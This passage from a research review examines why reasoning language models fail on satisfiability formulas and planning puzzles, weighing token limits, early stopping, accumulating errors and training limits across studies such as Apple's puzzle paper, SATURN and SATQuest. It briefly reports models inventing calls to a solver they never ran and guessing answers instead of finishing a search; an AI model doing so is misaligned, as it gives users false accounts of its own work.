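A direct test would be to give one model the same formulas under several budgets. If the budget limits the model, each doubling should raise the size at which it fails by the same number of variables. If the model fails because of errors, or stops with much of its budget unused, a larger budget should make little difference.

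Comparing older models with newer ones can't distinguish between these explanations, because halving a constant error rate also adds s variables, and newer models usually have larger budgets and make fewer errors.

The decline can also be gradual. If the hardest formulas of a given size take 16 times as long as the easiest, the difference is four doublings. With s = 11, a model would go from solving all formulas to solving none over about 44 variables.

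Hazra and colleagues found that the length of R1's output grew polynomially with the length of the prompt. This does not rule out an exponential search, because their formulas had at most ten variables. Between three and ten variables, 2^(0.089n) grows by only about 54%, so the exponential part would be hard to detect.

### Why it cannot explain failures at ten variables

With ten variables, even brute force takes relatively few steps. A formula at the threshold has about 43 clauses, so testing all 1,024 assignments takes at most about 44,000 checks. Rejecting each assignment at the first clause it violates reduces this to about eight checks per assignment on average for a random formula, or about 8,200 in all.

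Backtracking reduces the work much further. The transformer that Pan and colleagues built by hand needed at most 139 tokens for formulas of this size. A more verbose model might need a hundred times as many, but that would still be under 14,000, less than half of R1's 32,000-token limit. Yet R1 failed on some ten-variable formulas, including the one with only 30 clauses.

The explanation also doesn't account for R1's low score on the 80-variable formulas with one clause per variable, which require almost no search. The number of variables therefore can't show that a search was too long without also knowing how much search the formula requires and whether the model reached its output limit.

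The explanation is most plausible for formulas near the threshold with about 50 variables or more. A complete search of such a formula, written in ordinary prose, could exceed the token budgets of the early reasoning models, in which case even a model that made no mistakes would run out of space.

### Leaving the search to a solver

A model doesn't have to write out the search if it can pass the formula to a solver. Hazra and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo in an experiment they call SAT-Translate. They gave the model the restaurant puzzles and asked it only to write the diners' preferences as a logical formula, keeping the names of the dishes. MiniSAT then solved the formula.

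Accuracy was close to 100% at every density, including the hard region. The amount the model has to write is now proportional to the number of clauses, however much search the formula needs.

The result doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo's own searches had been too long to write. The solver also eliminates propagation mistakes, forgotten assignments and searches that stop too early. The problems had at most ten variables, so those errors are a more likely reason for the improvement than a lack of room to write out the search.

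The translation was also unusually easy. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could have converted the puzzles without a language model, because they all followed the same template. Ordinary descriptions of a problem can be ambiguous or leave conditions unstated. If the problem is translated wrongly, the solver will still give a correct answer for the formula it receives, and that answer won't show the mistake.

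Other researchers have combined models and solvers in different ways. In SatLM, by Ye and colleagues, a language model writes a formal description of the problem and a solver works out the answer. In Logic-LM, the solver also gives the model feedback. Jha and colleagues instead used solvers during training to provide the rewards for reinforcement learning.

A model that can run code could also write its own solver, since a basic backtracking program takes only a few dozen lines. Its success would then depend on whether the program was correct and how long it could run, and hardly at all on the length of the model's chain of thought. Scores from models with and without the ability to run code therefore measure different abilities.

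A solver lets a model handle much larger formulas, but there is still a limit. In the notation that Pan and colleagues used, a clause takes four tokens, so a model could use 32,000 tokens to give a solver a formula with 8,000 clauses and, at the threshold, about 1,900 variables. At the growth rate that Cocco and Monasson measured, a plain backtracking search on that formula would have more than 2¹⁶⁰ branching points, too many for any computer to explore.

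## Explanation: the model stops early or is cut off

If a search is too long to write out, the model should use up its token budget before it fails. Many failed searches end sooner. R1 left part of the search tree unexplored on a 30-clause formula that was small enough to search completely within its limit. A failed run can end in at least three ways, and most tests mark them all the same:

- The model gives up with much of its budget unused.
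- The token limit or a timeout ends the run, as happened with most of GPT-5's runs on 50-variable formulas.
- The model has a method that works but declines to write out a very long answer.

Raising the token limit helps only if that limit ended the run. A model that stops early instead of listing thousands of steps may still be able to write a program that lists them.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known evidence that reasoning models stop early comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). It tested models on planning puzzles, not satisfiability formulas, so its results apply to satisfiability only by analogy.

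"The Illusion of Thinking" used four puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves with N disks, and Checkers Jumping takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves with N pieces on each side. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

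Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared R1 with V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. All could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and replayed the moves in a simulator. An answer was correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

They filtered out answers that did not follow the requested format, so the number of answers behind each success rate varies. For example, they report that R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which is impossible with 25 answers but would fit 4 out of 22.

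The results depended on puzzle size. On small puzzles, the general-purpose models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero. This remained true when the general-purpose models could make many attempts, up to the same total number of tokens as the reasoning models.

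### Less thinking on harder puzzles

The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, however, the chains became shorter, even though they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues call this decline counterintuitive and suggest that it reflects a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also extracted the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered in its chain of thought. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, the correct solution usually came late, after several wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, no correct solution appeared.

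The shorter chains of thought could be a cause of failure or a symptom of it. A model that stops before it has worked out a solution will probably answer wrongly. But a model that has settled on a wrong approach may also write less, and in that case more tokens would not help. We cannot tell which is happening from the token counts alone.

With eight and ten disks, the answers went wrong long before the model would have had to stop writing. The first illegal or mistaken move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves with eight disks, and after about 100 of 1,023 with ten. With 12 disks, models sometimes failed before move 50, although they got past move 100 with ten. If the chance of an error were the same at every move, the first error should come at about the same point with ten disks and 12.

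Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. This suggests that the models struggled more with carrying out the steps than with finding a method, but they may have already known this famous algorithm.

In a November 2025 revision, the researchers repeated the test with Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no meaningful improvement. However, the pseudocode they supplied is a backtracking search, which tries every possible move and returns to an earlier position when it gets stuck. A model that followed it would still have had to search, much as it would for a satisfiability problem.

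### Were the answers too long to write?

A few days after Apple's paper appeared, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the tests. Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors, according to the news site The Decoder. Gary Marcus used this to defend Apple's findings in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Some of the comment's objections are still worth checking.

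One objection is that long answers may not fit within the limit. Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move for the Tower of Hanoi, which gives these lengths for the final list of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A complete answer therefore exceeds the 64,000-token limit from 13 disks onwards. But the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes less than 5% of the limit. The prompt also required models to include complete lists of moves while thinking, but writing the eight-disk list twice would take only about 5,100 tokens.

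In an early version of the comment, Lawsen assumed that models wrote out the whole list again at every step, so they would reach the limit at around seven disks. After readers pointed out that models do not do this, Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit. In the revised comment, Lawsen argues instead that models stop because they misjudge how much they can write, and cites an output another user had posted online, in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

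That output shows that a model can decline to write out a long answer, but not how often this happened in Apple's experiment. Declining to write out an answer also does not explain a wrong move early in one.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length objection in a replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro puzzles with three to ten disks and asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The answers were short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The exact threshold is uncertain because they ran only ten trials per size, but long answers cannot have been the main problem.

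Tokens per request also fell once the puzzles became too hard. This is better evidence of declining effort than the total token count, which drops whenever a trial ends early because of a mistake.

In a second setup, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. They did worse, struggling from four disks onwards, but kept writing a lot. In most trials they made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. So Gemini could fail at the same puzzle whether its effort fell or held steady.

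### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no success rates and acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics.

According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly sees the shorter outputs as good judgment, because a model that can write a script has little reason to carry out thousands of error-prone moves one by one. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) also attributes the collapse partly to the experiment and calls it an "agentic gap".

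Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the reasoning themselves. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model could produce one from memory. Both points are reasonable. A correct program shows that the model can state a working method, but not that it can follow the method for 255 moves without a mistake.

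### River crossings with no solution

The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple included such cases in its original experiment and counted models as failing when they did not solve them. This is like demanding a satisfying assignment for an unsatisfiable formula.

The revised paper drops these cases. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their findings still stand because most of the models failed even with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake by the fourth crossing. They suggest that larger versions of the puzzle may be rare in the training data.

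Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable cases, with boats for two to four people and up to 100 pairs. Gemini had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, so not all reasoning models of that time failed with three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably solved even the puzzle with 100 pairs.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat that holds four people makes the puzzle easy. One pair can stay with the boat, take another pair across, and return for the next. Every actor stays with their own agent, so this never breaks the rules. Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but the model only has to repeat the same two, over and back.

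The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three. Such a boat can get at most five pairs across, so these puzzles lie close to the boundary between solvable and unsolvable. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this with the hard region of satisfiability problems. The comparison is loose, since it rests on a few configurations with ten trials each, but it again shows that size is a poor measure of difficulty.

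Gemini also wrote the most on these hardest cases, where its success rate was lowest. The step-by-step Tower of Hanoi test did not show this pattern, so shorter thinking is not a reliable sign that a puzzle is too hard.

### Which of Apple's findings survive

Shojaee and colleagues also addressed the suggestion that random errors in long answers caused the collapse. A language model normally picks each token at random from its likely options, but at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. At temperature zero, R1 failed at eight disks. With random sampling, it succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and failed at nine. The researchers concluded that sampling was not the main cause.

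The test is weaker than it looks. The Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks, so at temperature zero the model should give nearly the same answer every time, and the result for each size rests on little more than one attempt. The model can also still make mistakes at temperature zero, because the most likely token can be wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli used a different version of the puzzle and found evidence that errors accumulate. They used ten disks, labelled them in random order to rule out memorised solutions, and asked only for the first c moves. Accuracy collapsed as c increased and followed their error formula. Because the number of disks was fixed, the size of the puzzle cannot explain the collapse.

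The objections do not explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, which began at sizes where the answer fitted easily within the output limit and still occurred when models were asked for shorter outputs. The reported fall in thinking tokens still accurately describes what R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini did on most of these puzzles. The objections do invalidate the River Crossing results for six or more pairs, and the failures with three pairs apply only to some models.

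The claim of a fundamental limit has less support. Accumulating errors could produce a similar collapse, and later models collapse at higher difficulty levels. In the 2026 tests by Utsho and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the first models to fail on most of the harder puzzles, while GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview could still solve them at considerably higher levels. The models generally reached the highest levels on the Tower of Hanoi and failed at lower levels on satisfiability and graph colouring, although levels are not directly comparable across puzzles.

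### The Tents puzzle

*Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) reported a fall in effort three months before Apple's paper did. The study used the Tents puzzle, in which the player places one tent next to each tree on a grid. Tents may not touch, even diagonally, and numbers at the edge show how many tents belong in each row and column.

The example in their prompt is a 4 × 4 grid with three trees:

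| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Tents in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | | tree | | 2 |
| Row 2 | | tree | | | 0 |
| Row 3 | tree | | | | 0 |
| Row 4 | | | | | 1 |
| Tents in column | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |

Row 1 needs two tents that do not touch, so one must be in column 4 and the other in column 1 or 2. Column 1 is impossible because that corner has no tree beside it. The tents in row 1 are therefore in columns 2 and 4, which leaves column 1 for the tent in row 4.

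A program can solve these puzzles in time proportional to the number of squares, so an exponentially long search cannot explain why models fail on larger grids. This makes the puzzle a useful comparison for satisfiability.

Estermann and Wattenhofer tested R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B-Preview. None of them solved a grid with more than 100 squares. On the grids they solved, the number of tokens R1 and o3-mini wrote grew roughly in proportion to the number of squares.

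When all attempts are counted, o3-mini's output was longest on problems of about 100 squares and got shorter on larger ones. Estermann and Wattenhofer suggest a kind of "frustration" effect. Their abstract presents the decline as a general finding, but they saw it only in o3-mini, and the other models failed without showing it.

OpenAI lets users choose low, medium or high reasoning effort for o3-mini. At the high setting, the model wrote more and solved larger grids, up to 10 × 10, so the size at which it failed depended partly on how much it wrote. It also used more tokens on small grids that it could solve at the lower settings.

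### Guessing in place of calculation

A model can also stop calculating while it continues to write. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini on generated mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, with 100 problems at each level. Accuracy fell from near-perfect to almost zero on many tasks, although the solutions would have fitted within the models' limits.

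R1's answers got longer as the problems got harder, then shorter at the highest difficulty levels of some tasks. At every level, its wrong answers were longer than its right ones, so R1 usually didn't fail because it wrote too little compared with other attempts at the same level.

Sun and colleagues examined R1's failed attempts to find the rank of a matrix, a task with a standard step-by-step method. They had o4-mini label each line as a calculation, a guess about the final answer, or something else. Calculations made up about 65% of the text at the easiest level and less than 40% at level 7, while guesses became more common. The calculations R1 did make were more accurate at the higher levels.

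A growing rate of arithmetic errors does not easily explain this. It fits better with a model that avoids long, tedious work. But the analysis covers only failed attempts and relies on another model's labels. The calculations R1 attempted on the hardest problems may also have been the easier ones.

More attempts did not always help either. Sun and colleagues gave models up to 32 attempts per problem on one counting task. Success approached 100% at the easier levels but was zero at level 6, although a suitable program needed to consider only 36 different states in their example.

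If R1 behaves similarly on satisfiability problems, it might guess that a formula is unsatisfiable instead of finishing the search. Its failure on the 30-clause formula looks like this, but one example does not show how common the behaviour is.

### Giving up late

The declining effort that researchers reported in 2025 also appears in some newer models. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compares output lengths at four levels of difficulty. In failed runs, the average length fell from 79,100 tokens at the easiest level to 54,800 at the hardest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models also switched strategies more often per thousand tokens, which suggests that they abandoned each approach sooner.

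Over all attempts, the pattern doesn't hold for GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, which wrote slightly more on the hardest problems than on the easiest. An attempt of 54,800 tokens is also long, even if the same model wrote more on easier problems.

*TopoBench* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to classify 900 chains of thought that DeepSeek V3.2 wrote on difficult spatial puzzles. DeepSeek solved 308 puzzles and failed on 592. It openly gave up in 464 of the failures, or 78%.

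| Outcome | Runs | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 308 | 21,801 |
| Gave up | 464 | 42,425 |
| Other failure | 128 | 34,632 |

Every run in which DeepSeek V3.2 gave up was at least 22,000 tokens long, and most were close to the maximum length. The model therefore worked for a long time without success and usually gave up when few tokens were left, rather than declining to try. A score alone would not distinguish this from giving up early. A larger token budget is more likely to help here than when a model stops halfway.

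### What larger budgets change

A token limit can produce a steep drop in accuracy all by itself. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives results for one model on one task with different limits:

| Token limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Doubling the token limit from 256 to 512 raised accuracy by 40 percentage points, and doubling it again added one more point. The paper recommends checking how many answers the limit cut off before interpreting a low score. QwQ-32B's score of zero on 30-variable formulas would fail this check because the limit cut off most of its failed answers.

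Cutting a model off partway through its reasoning can hurt accuracy more than having it skip reasoning altogether. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 53% accuracy at half its usual token budget when it wrote no reasoning, but only 17% when its chain of thought was cut off. Grok lost far less accuracy under tighter limits, so the same budget can hurt some reasoning models much more than others.

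Raising the token limit does not allow every run to finish. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports that raising it from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens reduced the share of cut-off runs from 44% to 11%. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes runs on mathematics problems that never settle on an answer, however many tokens they get. A simple classifier could partly predict these failures from the model's internal state after only 150 tokens, so some runs may go wrong long before they reach the limit.

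Researchers can also force a model to continue. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) describes one method, which inserts the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to finish before reaching a minimum length. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared forced and naturally long reasoning in R1-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output, using a set of mathematics problems:

| Length in tokens | Accuracy, naturally long | Accuracy, forced |
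|---|---|---|
| 6,000–8,000 | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| 10,000–12,000 | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 47.3% | 48.2% |

Forcing the model to continue did not raise its accuracy at these lengths. Longer reasoning helped on the hardest problems, but only up to about 7,500 tokens. Models tend to finish easy problems early, so the decline in accuracy among naturally long runs does not prove that extra thinking causes errors. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* found that this selection effect explained the drop in accuracy among unfinished runs in its main tests.

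Higher effort settings have greatly improved some current models' results. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on 125 interactive visual puzzles. Raising the setting from lowest to highest increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate from 29.6% to 74.4%, GPT-6 Sol's from 28.8% to 52.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%. But the amount of thinking did not explain why some models did better than others. At the medium setting, GPT-6 Astra performed best and used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used about 24,000 and solved 32% of the puzzles.

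High effort settings can also lead to more timeouts. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), 35% of requests failed at the highest effort setting, all after one to four hours, which suggests a time limit on the server. GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 Sudoku puzzles at that setting, so a few timeouts could have changed its score considerably. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 check its work and try again raised its score from 24 to 28 of 84 puzzles.

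These tests did not use satisfiability formulas, and most of the tasks did not require a systematic search. The closest comparison is *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* (2026), which trained a model to solve puzzles about binary numbers by writing out a search with backtracking. The model solved 96.13% of the puzzles and failed on 62. In 30 of the failures, it reached its length limit at about 7,500 tokens. In 29, it made a mistake in the search or lost track of it.

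If the model had solved all 30 of the puzzles on which it was cut off, its accuracy would have been about 98%. That is an upper limit, because the puzzles that needed the most backtracking also gave it the most chances to make a mistake. A larger budget could have prevented at most about half of the failures, even for a model trained specifically to backtrack.

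## Explanation: the problems lie beyond what training taught

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned rewards on the training problems. If those problems were mostly small, a model may never have learned to keep track of a long search, and its accuracy would collapse at about the size of its largest training problems. Its methods might also work only in the notation it trained on.

If this explanation is right, further training on satisfiability problems should move the collapse to larger formulas, and the gains should fade as the test problems become less like the training problems. Training clearly matters, since R1 does far better than V3 on random 3-SAT although both come from the same base model. The small transformers that Pan and colleagues trained to search also did badly on formulas with more variables than they had trained on. But DeepSeek and OpenAI have not published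 the problems they trained their reasoning models on, so outsiders can't check whether those models fail where their training problems ended.

### Paths through graphs and proofs

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing the models' limits with the complexity of real-world problems. They gave models a list of one-way links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. If the links are 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, and the task is to get from 5 to 6, the first step could go to 4 or to 3, and a model has to look two steps ahead to know that 3 is right. They call this distance the lookahead and varied it from 2 to 800. A simple program solves these problems in time proportional to their size, so an exponentially long search cannot explain a failure.

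On an older set of graph problems, R1 found 96% of the paths and o3-mini 99%, but the average lookahead was at most about 1.8. On the new graphs, their accuracy dropped abruptly at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, or sooner if more links left the starting point, and then fell to zero. The researchers also turned the graphs into rules like "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", but with invented words, and asked only for the next step of a proof. On this task, accuracy fell to the guessing rate at a lookahead of about 16 to 32.

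In most of the real-world graphs that Rameshkumar and colleagues examined, a lookahead of 100 is at about the 99th percentile. They conclude that reasoning models don't generalise beyond the complexity typical of their training. The proofs fit this conclusion less well. In a large collection of mathematical proofs, half have more than 16 lines and a quarter more than 32, so the models failed at lengths common in real mathematics. However, the number of lines is only a rough equivalent of lookahead.

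The models' results also fit a simpler explanation, that errors accumulate, at least as well as they fit a limit set by training. The researchers read 20 of the chains of thought in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a listed link partway along the path, and in the other five it had missed one of the two links leaving the starting point. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits. The models failed even on long chains with no branches, but were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the links in the order of the path. Reordering the list makes each link easier to find without shortening the path.

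### SATURN's curriculum

A more direct test is to train a model on formulas and see how far the improvement extends. *SATURN* did this with two small models, of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. All the formulas were satisfiable, and the models earned a reward only for a complete satisfying assignment.

To order the formulas by difficulty, the researchers used the estimate

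D = log₂ n + 2 log₂ m − k + n/k

for a formula with n variables and m clauses of k literals each. Doubling the number of clauses adds 2 to the estimate, and longer clauses lower it because they are easier to satisfy. The derivation is loose. It treats the number of ways to satisfy a single clause, 2ᵏ − 1, as if it were the number of solutions to the whole formula. The estimate is therefore only as good as its fit to the results, and for the trained 7B model it explained only about half of the variation in success within three attempts.

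Training went from easy to hard. The 1.5B model started with formulas of five variables and five clauses, and the 7B model with five variables and 13 clauses. Before each stage, the researchers tested the model on 40 new formulas. If the 1.5B model solved more than 50% on the first attempt, or the 7B model more than 75%, they added one or two clauses. Otherwise they trained it on batches of 250 formulas until it passed.

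The smaller model's success rate rose from 36.7% to 70.3% on five-clause formulas and from an average of 3.6% to 10.2% on ten harder kinds of formula. The table shows results for the 7B model, which trained on 500 formulas with 13 clauses and then 500 with 15.

| Literals per clause | Variables | Clauses | Estimated difficulty | Before training | After training | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
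| 3 | 5 | 13 | 8.4 | 53.9% | 89.5% | 82% |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 8.8 | 39.3% | 85.4% | 83% |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 9.6 | 19.2% | 66.4% | 75% |
| 3 | 7 | 20 | 10.8 | 21.5% | 64.6% | 72% |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 10.3 | 12.3% | 44.7% | 62% |
| 3 | 7 | 40 | 12.8 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 35% |
| 6 | 7 | 40 | 8.6 | 24.4% | 36.4% | 28% |

Training raised the success rate by 47 percentage points at 20 clauses, but by only 6 on the three-literal formulas with 40 clauses. This comparison exaggerates how much the benefit faded, because the success rate on those longer formulas still nearly quadrupled. The last column gives a fairer measure, the reduction in the average number of fatal errors per attempt, E. If these errors are independent, a model succeeds with probability e^(−E), so we can calculate E before and after training from the two success rates. If training had made every step more reliable by the same factor, E would have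 fallen by the same factor in every row.

Instead, it falls from more than 80% on formulas like those in training to about 30% on formulas with 40 clauses. The calculation is rough because formulas of the same size vary in difficulty, but the drop is too large to come only from low starting scores. The training explanation predicts this pattern.

The model improved most on formulas whose text resembled its training formulas in length and layout. Estimated difficulty does not explain the gains, because formulas with six literals per clause have almost the same estimate as the training formulas, yet the model improved less on them than on any others in the table. Going from five variables to seven at 20 clauses had little effect on the improvement, but doubling the number of clauses had a large one. Training also limited the model's answers to 8,192 tokens, which may have discouraged the longer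 answers that a 40-clause formula needs.

The trained models' average score on five tests in mathematics, science and programming also rose, from 43.4% to 48.2% for the smaller model and from 61.7% to 63.4% for the larger. After a third round of training, the smaller model's average fell to 46.9% and the larger model's rose to 64.8%. The researchers suggest that progress levels off partly because the reasoning needed for satisfiability grows exponentially. This growth is unlikely to matter with five variables, which have only 32 possible assignments.

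The order of training mattered more. The 7B model could already solve 39% of 15-clause formulas, but training it only on those lowered its average on the other tests from 61.7% to 53.5%. Training on a mix of 13-clause and 15-clause formulas left the average at 61.7%. Only the easy-to-hard order raised it, to 63.4%.

### The same formula in another notation

Writing a formula in a different notation doesn't change the search needed to solve it, so comparing notations can separate the effect of an unfamiliar problem from that of a longer one. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in August 2025, presents each formula in four ways. The first is ordinary mathematical notation, such as x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃. The second is the DIMACS format that solvers read, in which the same clause becomes "1 -2 3 0". The third is a story in which Alice is happy if she gets a crunchy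 chocolate cookie, a chewy vanilla one or a crunchy peanut one. The fourth is also a story, but it describes what would make each person unhappy.

The test contains 140 pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, with 3 to 16 variables and four clauses per variable. The table shows how often three reasoning models found a satisfying assignment.

| Notation | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
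|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 86% | 76% | 85% |
| DIMACS | 87% | 67% | 75% |
| Story about happiness | 90% | 57% | 39% |
| Story about unhappiness | 80% | 61% | 50% |

The notation hardly affected o3-mini but made a large difference to R1 and QwQ-32B. With 140 formulas, chance could account for most of R1's 9-point drop on DIMACS, but not for its 19-point drop on the first story. The stories also have to be translated into logic, so unfamiliar notation isn't the only possible reason for the lower scores on them. DIMACS needs almost no translation, but Zhao and colleagues found that R1 and QwQ-32B often worked directly on the lists of numbers and confused positive literals with negative ones, or forgot that one true literal is enough to satisfy a clause.

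The benchmark also includes three tasks beyond the decision and search versions: satisfying as many clauses as possible, finding a minimal set of clauses whose removal makes the formula satisfiable, and finding a minimal set that is contradictory on its own. The last was the hardest, and even o3-mini solved only 14% of the cases written in mathematical notation. On complex problems, models often invented calls to a solver, as o1-preview may have done in Marino's test.

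Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model that initially solved 18% of the search problems in mathematical notation. They trained separate copies on three tasks: search in mathematical notation, search in the happiness story, and satisfying as many clauses as possible in mathematical notation. The training formulas had three to eight variables and 2.1 to 4 clauses per variable.

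Both copies trained on mathematical notation improved at their own task, and Zhao and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to formulas with more than eight variables. But the evaluation set also includes smaller formulas, so the overall accuracy doesn't show how much of the gain came from the larger ones.

After training on search in mathematical notation, the model improved very little on problems written as stories or in DIMACS. It wrote long but faulty answers to the DIMACS problems, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to one style of reasoning. Neither a longer search nor a shortage of statistical cues can explain this, because the formulas are logically the same in every notation.

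Transfer between tasks worked in only one direction. The copy trained to satisfy as many clauses as possible also got better at finding satisfying assignments, but the copy trained to find satisfying assignments did not get better at the first task. On a satisfiable formula, the best possible assignment satisfies every clause, so a good method for the first task also solves the second.

### A collapse that training did not move

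*Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against this explanation. It tested whether models could tell if a set of premises made a statement true, false or undetermined, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Its complexity measure takes the square root of a weighted count of the logical operators in a problem plus the number of reasoning steps. As this measure increased, accuracy stayed fairly level over some ranges, dropped sharply in one or two places, and ended near the guessing rate. The measure's correlation with accuracy is about −0.4, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

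The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems written both in ordinary language and in logical notation. They started with easier problems and kept these in the training data as they added harder ones. Average accuracy on five test sets rose by 1.26 percentage points when the model answered directly and by 3.95 points when it wrote a chain of thought. Training on easy problems first and then only on harder ones made the model forget what it had learned.

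On the researchers' own test set, accuracy with a chain of thought rose at every level of complexity:

| Complexity | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75.5% | 84.0% | 8.5 |
| Medium | 58.4% | 64.2% | 5.8 |
| High | 39.4% | 46.8% | 7.4 |

The paper describes the gain at high complexity as the largest, but in these figures the gain at low complexity is slightly larger. The high-complexity gain is still substantial. If the model guessed whenever it couldn't solve a problem, the share it solved without guessing rose from about 9% to 20%.

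*Logical Phase Transitions* nevertheless concludes that neither training nor a chain of thought delays, shifts or removes the collapse, and attributes this to the design of current models. That conclusion depends on locating the collapse at the steepest part of the curve, which stayed in the same place. The whole curve rose, however, so the hardest level at which the model reaches any given success rate may well have moved. The training was also light. It made one pass through the examples, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and taught the model to imitate written solutions instead of rewarding correct answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about what longer reinforcement learning could achieve.

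### How much training greater depth requires

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how much reinforcement learning it takes to extend the range of problems a model can solve. They built logic problems in which exactly one of several conclusions follows from the given facts. They made each of the other conclusions unprovable by removing or altering one fact that its proof needs. They could set the depth of the proof separately from the kinds of rule, which ranged from simple "if-then" rules to rules with "and", "not", "or" and "everyone".

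The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the proof's depth. With "if-then" rules alone, the exponent was 1.05, so doubling the depth took about twice as much training. With all the kinds of rule, it was 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as much. A curriculum reduced the training needed. Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long problems are not fundamental to the architecture. One of the researchers, Abulhair Saparov, also co-wrote the 2025 study of graphs and proofs, which had cast doubt on whether current models could generalise beyond their training.

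They also trained Qwen3-4B on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas like SATURN's, starting with five variables and 15 clauses and working up to 12 variables and 36 clauses. The model reached 90% accuracy on the largest formulas after 105 training updates, so a curriculum can teach a small model to solve much larger formulas than the five-variable ones used to train SATURN's models. The improvement on other kinds of problems stopped growing once the training formulas reached ten variables and 30 clauses.

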